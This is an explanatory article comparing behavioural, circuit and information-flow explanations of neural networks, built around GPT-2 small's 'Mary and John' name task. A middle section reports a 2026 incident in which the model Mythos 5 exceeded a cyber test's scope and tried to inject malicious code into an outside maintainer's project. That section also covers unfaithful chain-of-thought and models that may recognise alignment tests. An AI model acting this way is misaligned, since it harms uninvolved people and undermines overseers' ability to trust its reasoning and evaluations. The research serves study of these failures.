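# Explaining neural networks by how information moves across their layers, compared with behavioural and circuit explanations

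## Three ways to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or the name of an object. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds them using stored values called weights, applies a simple non-linear step and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Engineers choose how many layers there are and how they connect. A training procedure then sets the weights, adjusting them over a huge number of examples to improve the outputs, so nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses.

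Researchers can read every number in a network, repeat any run exactly and change any value, yet still not understand how the network does its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a paradox.

Attempts to close that gap come in three kinds. A behavioural explanation uses only the network's inputs and outputs, including anything the network writes about itself. In a circuit explanation, researchers pick out a small part of the computation and claim that it carries out the task. An information-flow explanation describes what information is present at each place in the network and how it passes to later places.

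### Inside a transformer

Much of the recent work is on transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, because it has only twelve layers, with twelve attention heads in each.

A language model of this type first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and the network adds further numbers that encode the token's position. From then on each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds twice. If h stands for the vectors of all tokens together, one layer does the following (leaving out a rescaling step):

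h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Since the blocks only add to the vector, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything they added. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) single out this additive structure as one reason transformers are suited to analysis. It lets a researcher split a result into contributions from separate components.

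An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one token to another. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights, transforms the sum and adds it to the current token's residual stream. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function to each entry and shrinks the result back to the original length. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

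### One prompt, three explanations

A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the name, using sentences of this form with varying names, places and objects.

Someone who looks only at behaviour would start with scores. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The two success rates probably differ because of the scoring, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word first. A behavioural explanation of the successes might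 be the rule "the output is the name that occurs only once", which anyone can test on more sentences.

For a circuit explanation, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" is repeated, others use that information to direct the last group of heads away from "John", and the last group copies the other name.

An information-flow explanation tracks what information reaches each position. At first, the vector for the final word "to" contains nothing about either person. The information that "John" has occurred before becomes available at the second "John", then moves to "to", where it influences which name arrives later. *VISIT* (2023) translates vectors inside a model into the vocabulary words they most favour. With this method, "Mary" first appeared as the top word in an attention block's input at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, close to the output.

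Circuit and flow explanations overlap. Barez and colleagues define the connections in a circuit as information flow between its parts, and Wang and colleagues found their circuit by tracing information backwards from the output. But a circuit leaves out all but the few parts claimed to be sufficient for one task, whereas a flow explanation starts with every position at every layer, whatever the task.

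### Measuring information in bits

"Information" has a precise meaning in the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information measures how much that uncertainty shrinks, on average, for someone who learns the value of another variable T:

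I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known.

Suppose the test sentence has four equally likely versions. The first clause has either "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and the giver in the second clause is either John or Mary. Let X be the version the network receives, so H(X) is two bits. If one layer has a different activation for each version, its mutual information with X is two bits. If the next layer's activation depends only on who the giver is, two versions share each activation, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If a third layer is noisy and its activation indicates the wrong giver a quarter of the time, the mutual information drops to about 0.19 bits.

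The data processing inequality states that if a layer T₂ depends on the input X only through an earlier layer T₁, then T₂ can't contain more information about X than T₁ does, or I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁). Once the second layer in the example has dropped the order of the names, no later layer can recover it. The task doesn't require the order, because the right answer depends only on who the giver is, and the second layer still contains that full bit of information. The information bottleneck theory of learning starts from this difference between information about the input and information about the answer.

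Mutual information can cause confusion in transformers because the data processing inequality compares whole layers, with all token positions taken together, so a single position can gain information. Before the first layer, the vector at "to" is identical in all four versions of the prompt, so it carries zero bits about the names. After a few attention heads have copied material to it, it may carry one bit.

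Mutual information also doesn't measure whether information is in a format that later components can use. For example, a layer might have two on-off values, one for whether Mary comes first and one for whether the repeated name is the one that came first. Together they determine the answer, so they carry the full bit about it, but neither value alone gives any clue. A later component that can only compare a weighted sum of the two values with a threshold would get at most three of the four versions right.

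### Changing an activation to see what follows

Bits describe what is present. To learn what the output depends on, researchers intervene. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value. Activation patching replaces it with the activation that the network computed on a different input. In both cases the rest of the computation then proceeds as usual, and Barez and colleagues define the effect as a simple difference:

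effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

M is a score computed from the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To patch a head in the test sentence, a researcher runs the network on a version in which Mary is the giver, stores what the head computed, and inserts it into the run on the original sentence, in which John is the giver. If the output shifts towards "John", the answer depends on something the head computed.

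The choice of neutral value affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They therefore used mean ablation, which substitutes an average over many sentences. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary test sentence contains a repeated name and the average would preserve that clue. They also averaged only within the same sentence template, to keep the grammar intact. An ablated head then has the same output for every sentence of a template, so it carries zero bits about the names, though it may still signal that some name belongs there.

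### The case for following information

Supporters of flow explanations make three separate claims, and each could be true without the others.

Explanations based on information flow cover the whole network. The circuit of Wang and colleagues consists only of attention heads. They left the feed-forward blocks untouched in their main experiments, having found that removing any single one after the first layer did little damage. But removing all of them after the first layer made the task impossible, so those blocks evidently contribute something that the 26 heads do not account for. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start instead from a graph that includes every token's vector at every stage, every head and every feed-forward block, and work back from the prediction. On the same type of sentence, they recovered most of the heads in the circuit, along with several that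 took part in nearly every trace but that the circuit omits. These were general-purpose heads, equally active on sentences without a repeated name. A reader interested only in what is special about this task can ignore them, but they are needed to explain how the network produced the word "Mary". However, the tracing method discards every connection below a chosen threshold, so the reader still sees only a selection of the network.

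Another claim is that a flow explanation is available for any prediction. Patching usually needs a contrastive prompt, an altered input that keeps most of the original but removes the feature under study. Someone has to design this prompt, and Ferrando and Voita found that results can change with the design. Their own tracing needs no such prompt and runs about a hundred times faster than an automated patching method. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) likewise builds one graph for a single prediction, showing which components feed which others, along what paths, and which input words matter. It also compares its scores with the effects of ablation within a layer, and finds rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.96 across the Pythia family of language models. That is good evidence for this way of measuring flow, but it does not carry over to mutual information, which can only describe how a network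 treats a collection of inputs because a single fixed sentence has zero entropy.

Supporters also hold that a flow explanation covers what is passed on as well as which part acts. This is the most attractive of the three claims and the hardest to support. A trace like Ferrando and Voita's measures how much of one vector came from another. To identify the subject matter, researchers need a further step, such as the translation into words that *VISIT* performs, or a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. The methods that work on any single prediction do not identify content without such a step, and mutual information, which is always information about something, does not apply to a single prediction, so no one measure yet has all three advantages.

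### Measurement and faithfulness

There are two kinds of objection to flow explanations. The first is that information flow is hard to measure. Estimating mutual information requires the probabilities of entire activation patterns, and with 768 numbers per token, no realistic sample covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. The substitutes for mutual information each measure something slightly different. *Every Component Is a Lookup* raises this problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass credit backwards from the output. It argues that different propagation rules give different scores, and that nothing determines what a score means or which rule is better. Barez and colleagues add that some attribution methods have proved insensitive to the network's weights, a serious flaw in methods meant to explain that network.

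The other family concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. Information can be present at some layer without any later component using it. The best-known warning comes from the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording, who applied the standard tools of their field to the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, while it ran *Donkey Kong* and two other games. One of those tools was Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts that this test produced a map of information flow between transistors that never revealed the chip's functional blocks, such as its arithmetic unit. This result should worry anyone who infers flow without intervening, but it has less force against methods that do intervene, since Granger causality relies only on observation.

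Circuit explanations face the same demand, and the usual test checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it meets both conditions, but that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Redundancy also makes the test harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads that copy the name only after the usual heads have been ablated, so ablation also changes what the remaining heads do.

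Even an explanation with a perfect score could describe a different procedure from the one the network follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from what they call explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. For every sentence with the same form as the test sentence, "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that was not mentioned last" give the same answer, but they are different procedures, and a network could follow either.

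### What philosophers ask of an explanation

The three kinds of explanation conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to study any system that processes information, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices in some notation, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon. Someone could know that the register adds without knowing whether it carries in decimal or binary, or have a list of its parts without knowing that it adds.

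Behavioural explanations belong at the computational level. Flow explanations target the middle level, which concerns how a system represents and transforms information. Circuit explanations are harder to place. He et al. put circuit studies at the implementation level, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi take that level to mean matrix multiplication on hardware. They hold that almost everything about it is already known and that the interesting claims about networks lie at higher levels.

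Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself rather than the software product around it, refer to entities that really exist in the network, give a continuous causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. Behavioural rules easily meet the last condition but do not attempt to give a causal chain. Circuit explanations are designed to meet all four. Flow explanations can be causal or merely statistical, depending on how they measure flow. In a statistical explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y. The mutual information between X and Y is greater than zero in exactly those cases, so a flow explanation based only on mutual information is statistical.

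According to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, an activation represents a property only if it has enough mutual information with that property, removing this information harms performance, and inserting it where it does not belong makes the network treat the input as having the property. The first condition requires a measurement, and the other two require interventions. A flow explanation that combined the measurement with the interventions would also meet the demand for a causal explanation.

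Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether there is one right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a unique internal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues would judge each division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and control. A circuit explanation and a flow explanation of the same output can therefore both be good on their view, while on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view the two compete. Williams and colleagues also defend behavioural work against those who dismiss it as shallow, because well-chosen inputs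 can rule out mechanisms. For example, a sentence in which the repeated name is not the last one mentioned would distinguish between the two rules for the Mary prompt.

The closest philosophical account to a flow explanation comes from work on biology. Ross, in *Causal concepts in biology*, argues that biologists distinguish pathways from mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts that produce a particular effect, and biologists expect it to be described in great detail. A pathway is a series of steps that something moves through, described without most of the detail and without a fixed effect to explain. For example, one fish species in San Francisco Bay has high levels of selenium, a toxic element, because it feeds on clams that are rich in it. Two other species feed on crustaceans and have low levels. The explanation doesn't depend on how any of these animals digests its food.

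Critics of this style of explanation, including the philosophers Craver and Darden, call it the vice of "chainology", a fascination with the links in a chain at the expense of how they work. Ross replies that biochemists regard the pathway from glucose to pyruvate as complete, although they do not yet have a complete mechanism for any enzyme. Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, thinks pathway models complement mechanistic ones, and distinguishes standing paths, such as blood vessels, from the routes that things take through them. This distinction suits transformers well because attention could connect "to" with every earlier word in the test sentence, but only some of those connections carry the name.

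Ross confines the argument to biology, so extending it to neural networks is an analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that blood leaves the heart to reach the arm, whereas a name that an attention head copies to a new position also stays at the original one, so later components can read it from either position.

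## What outputs alone can explain

To build a behavioural explanation, a researcher changes one feature of the input, keeps everything else the same, and records how the output changes. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing "store" with "station" should leave "Mary" as the predicted word, whereas making Mary the giver should change it to "John". If both results hold, the prediction depends on who gives the drink and not on where they went. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, because it shows what the output would have been if the input had been different.

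Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Researchers run both versions many times and compare how often the output has the property they care about.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can change one feature of the input and compare the outputs. If nothing else changes, the comparison shows that this feature caused the difference in output, but it doesn't show the steps in between. It can also be hard to change only one feature. Replacing "Mary" with a rare name changes who is present, but it may also change the number of tokens in the name.

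### Scores for input words

Some methods score every word of an input instead of testing one idea about it. The simplest deletes each word in turn and records the drop in the output, but this goes wrong when words interact. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a solution from game theory called the Shapley value. It imagines adding the words one at a time and averages what each word contributes over all possible orders:

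score of word i = average over orders of [f(earlier words and i) − f(earlier words)]

Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives 0 to an empty text, 0.8 to "good", −0.2 to "not" and −0.6 to "not good". Adding "good" changes the rating by 0.8 if the text is empty and by −0.4 if "not" is already there, so its score is the average, 0.2. Adding "not" changes the rating by −0.2 if the text is empty and by −1.4 if "good" is already there, so its score is −0.8. The two scores add up to −0.6, the rating of the full text. However, "good" gets a positive score even though adding it to "not" lowers the rating.

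A 20-word sentence has over a million subsets of words, so in practice SHAP uses only a sample of them. It also has to replace the missing words with something, much as ablation needs a neutral value. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, tried SHAP on a small sentiment classifier and found that the scores varied between runs and with the choice of background data. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the real text, gave steadier scores, but it needs access to the network's gradients. Kancharla judged the scores by eye, partly on whether the highlighted words matched human intuition. This is a poor test of faithfulness, because the network might rely on parts of the text that people would consider irrelevant, such as a comma.

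### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get malicious code into the project of a software maintainer unconnected to the test. No real-world harm resulted.

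During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests a simple behavioural explanation, that it attacked because it lacked the information that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with that information included.

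On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and carries on from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits to clarify the situation. Among other things, the edited summary stated that:

- the maintainer's account was long-standing and older than the exercise;
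- the account had come up only through a chance match of keywords, and the task never named it;
- the model was on the live public internet;
- the maintainer was not an authorised target;
- an attack would have consequences for real people;
- the attack would not lead to the protected data.

Some edits instead removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation, such as the project's low download counts.

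Given each edited summary, the model either resumed its task for up to 50 turns or answered direct questions about the maintainer. In the resumed task, a simulator with no internet access made up realistic responses to the model's actions. The researchers ran 25 samples of this task at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. Its answers did change: with about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

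So missing information does not explain the attack, because the facts about harm were in the input and the model could use them to answer a question. Yet they made no measurable difference to what it did next. An explicit prohibition had a large but unreliable effect. The facts may never have reached the part of the computation that selects the next action, or they may have reached it and had too little influence on the choice. The outputs cannot distinguish these two flows of information, because both would produce the same behaviour.

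Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning leans towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments, all in favour of a simulation. The most common one, in 90% of answers, cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also have such a file. When they questioned the model after every turn of the attack, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that the results so far suggested a real maintainer. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence, but they accept that their evidence is indirect.

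The mismatch between a model's answers and its actions also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch. It is therefore difficult to treat a model's answer as a readout of one stored belief that also governs its actions.

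### Whether written reasoning gives the causes of an answer

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. If those steps reliably gave the causes of the answer, outputs alone would explain a great deal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what that would require in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something unmentioned, and the steps must include every critical cause. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

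In most experiments, researchers plant a cause and check whether it appears in the model's text. Barez and colleagues describe one in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues put a hint directly into the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave that answer, though they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

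In other experiments, researchers look for answers that could not have come from the written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases such as a triangle problem in which the model first gives the longest side as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of its internals. The model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but the graph showed that it had partly relied on memorised sums of similar numbers.

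These experiments show, across several models and methods, that written reasoning can leave out a decisive cause. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Leaving out a cause is also less serious than inventing one, because a chain of thought that omits a memorised shortcut may still describe steps that contributed to the answer.

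In the more recent AISI replays, Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasoning text crucial to understanding the incident at all, but it comes from the model under investigation and they have no clear way to verify it. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Where the text did discuss the target, the model often justified the attack by describing the target as simulated. For that reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in a similar incident at the company. Even so, Barez and colleagues, who had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, estimate that 21.7% of them rely on it as an account of the model's internal reasoning.

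Each hint experiment is a counterfactual test. Researchers run the model with and without the hint, so they know when it affected the answer and can tell when the written reasoning leaves it out. When a measured effect and a written explanation disagree, researchers should trust the measured effect. They can also test the reasoning by altering one step and seeing whether the answer changes, but tracing what each step contributes to the answer requires access to the model's internals.

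### Same outputs, different computations

The two rules for the Mary prompt illustrate a general limit of behavioural evidence, which philosophers call underdetermination. If two networks give the same output for every input in a test set, that set cannot tell them apart. A better test would separate the two Mary rules, but no behavioural test could separate two networks that agree on every possible input. Such networks might still work differently, just as two programs can sort any list correctly by different methods.

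Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a clear case by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every string they labelled "true" was properly nested, like (()), and every string they labelled "false" had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit this data perfectly. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

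counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on 1,000 strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested. Sixty-six models labelled every one of these strings "true", in line with the counting rule, while 28 labelled at least 90% of them "false", in line with the nesting rule. Another 18 judged strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the original strings. The rest fell in between. Changing only the random start or the order of training examples could change the share labelled "false" by more than 90 percentage points.

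The same problem affects judgements about safety. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, in none. Opus 5.5 may be better aligned, or it may be better at recognising a test of alignment. In their reasoning, the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, but only better alignment predicts it elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in machine translation, where a system might respond to gender itself or to a profession that stands in for it. The paper argues that the two explanations can be distinguished only by testing their different predictions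 for unfamiliar inputs.

A natural reply is that behaviour is what users care about. If two translation systems translate every sentence anyone will ever enter identically, users lose nothing by not knowing how the systems differ. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science similarly hold that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden reality. Li and colleagues adopt this view for neural networks. AISI's researchers also give behaviour priority, recommending that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In the bracket experiment, a behavioural test revealed which rule each model followed.

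This reply works only for networks that agree on every input, not just on the inputs someone has tested, and language has too many possible inputs to test them all. The bracket test succeeded because the researchers knew both rules in advance and could write strings for which the rules gave different answers. If the goal is to predict behaviour, internals are worth examining whenever they improve predictions about untested inputs.

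### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given input correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, on five tasks that included the Mary and John task. Their baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer.

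The researchers' most successful method checks whether the model has computed the right intermediate result. In the name task, this result is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. They find the part of the activations that carries this result, then patch that part from a new sentence into runs on other sentences that the model answers correctly. If those runs output the name in the matching position, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

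Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On familiar sentences, the internal method scored 0.999 and confidence scored 0.935. When the researchers changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The internal method still scored 0.997, but confidence dropped to 0.767. The internal method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs of the five tasks.

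The internal method did less well where nobody knows the mechanism. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, it scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions share little beyond their format, so there is no detailed common procedure to check for. Confidence is also only one measure available from outputs. The study did not include a behavioural method such as checking whether the answer stays the same when a question is reworded several times. That would have been a fair comparison, because the internal method also needs several extra runs per question.

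Li and colleagues compared whole models instead of single answers. They looked for attention heads whose weights, at the end of an ordinary string, separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These weights show roughly where information could flow. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly rejected the badly nested strings. About a third of the models that mostly rejected those strings had no such head. All the models gave almost identical outputs on ordinary strings, so those outputs could hardly have been used to predict which models would reject the badly nested ones.

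However, some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions, then checked how this changed the model's performance on the badly nested strings. Models with heads that consistently favoured the violations got worse at rejecting these strings, as expected if the heads helped. But models with heads whose preference depended on how the string ended got better at rejecting them. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so someone testing only on familiar data would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

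This result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The findings probably differ because the studies predict different things. Across hundreds of models, a side effect of learning a rule can be as good a sign as the mechanism that applies it. Someone judging a single deployed model has no such population to compare it with, and is closer to the situation Huang and colleagues studied.

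Neither study involved a large reasoning model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials on an eight-billion-weight DeepSeek model, a probe that read the activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signals of the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points).

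## What circuits explain and how they are tested

A circuit explanation aims to identify the steps between input and output, which behavioural tests do not determine. Researchers first represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge runs from each node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

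### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using path patching. This technique changes what a head passes to one chosen destination, rather than to every later component as in ordinary activation patching, so it separates the head's direct effect from effects that run through other heads.

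In each trial, they ran the model on a test sentence but replaced the head's output along the chosen path with its output from a version of the sentence that used three unrelated names. That version repeated no name, so it had no right answer. They measured the effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A large drop meant that the path carried information needed for the task.

Wang and colleagues began with the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) caused large drops. At the word "to", these heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers took a name's vector from early in the network, applied one head's transformation to it and translated the result into vocabulary words. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with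 less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads push the output away from the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which partly determine where those heads attend. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from "to" back to the second "John". Patching these four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers named them S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence, John.

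The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous token heads have stored the information that "John" came just before. The seventh and last group consists of eight backup heads, which take over when name movers are ablated.

The list of heads leaves open whether the S-inhibition heads receive the repeated name itself or only the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from sentences that differed in only one of these respects. Altering the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop in score that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Altering the name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mostly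 pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make errors. If it rules out "John" because that name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it fails.

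### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

GPT-2 small scores an average of 3.56 on the Mary task. Ablating everything outside Wang and colleagues' circuit lowers that average by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's score.

This percentage can flatter a circuit, because a network may score above zero even with every component ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a formula that corrects for this:

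faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3, and the model with everything ablated scores 1. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67. The simple ratio, 3/4, is higher because it includes the point that the model scores even with everything ablated.

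A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Scores can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. A score of 3.48 is as much a failure to match the network as a low score is, although it can look like a success.

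Faithfulness also fails to detect missing parts when a network has spares. Imagine a network with two identical copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful, yet it would omit half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. If C is the circuit, M the full model, F the average score and K any set of parts taken from the circuit, they require that

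|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. In the example, removing the one known copy leaves an empty circuit that can't do the task, while the full model still can, so the gap is large.

Even if K consists of whole heads, there are more than 67 million ways to choose it from 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random sets and entire groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built up K step by step to maximise the gap found one of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers did not explain them.

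Many later studies, including work by Arora and colleagues, use a simpler measure of completeness. They ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model and put the resulting score into the formula above in place of the circuit's score. The ideal result is 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without the circuit.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary parts. A head passes if it affects the score once some set of other parts has been removed. Every head in the Mary circuit passed, but the standard was low, since the weakest head changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's score.

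Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that had no backup heads and no heads pushing against the answer. The smaller circuit fell short of the full model by only 0.1, so it scored better than theirs on faithfulness. Removing parts at random showed that it was incomplete, which is a good reason not to rely on faithfulness alone.

Finding such a circuit by hand is slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known automatic method, ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC starts with the whole graph, patches its edges and repeatedly removes those with the least effect on the output. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients instead of patching every edge. All these methods return a set of connections, so a researcher still has to work out what each part does.

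### Attribution graphs

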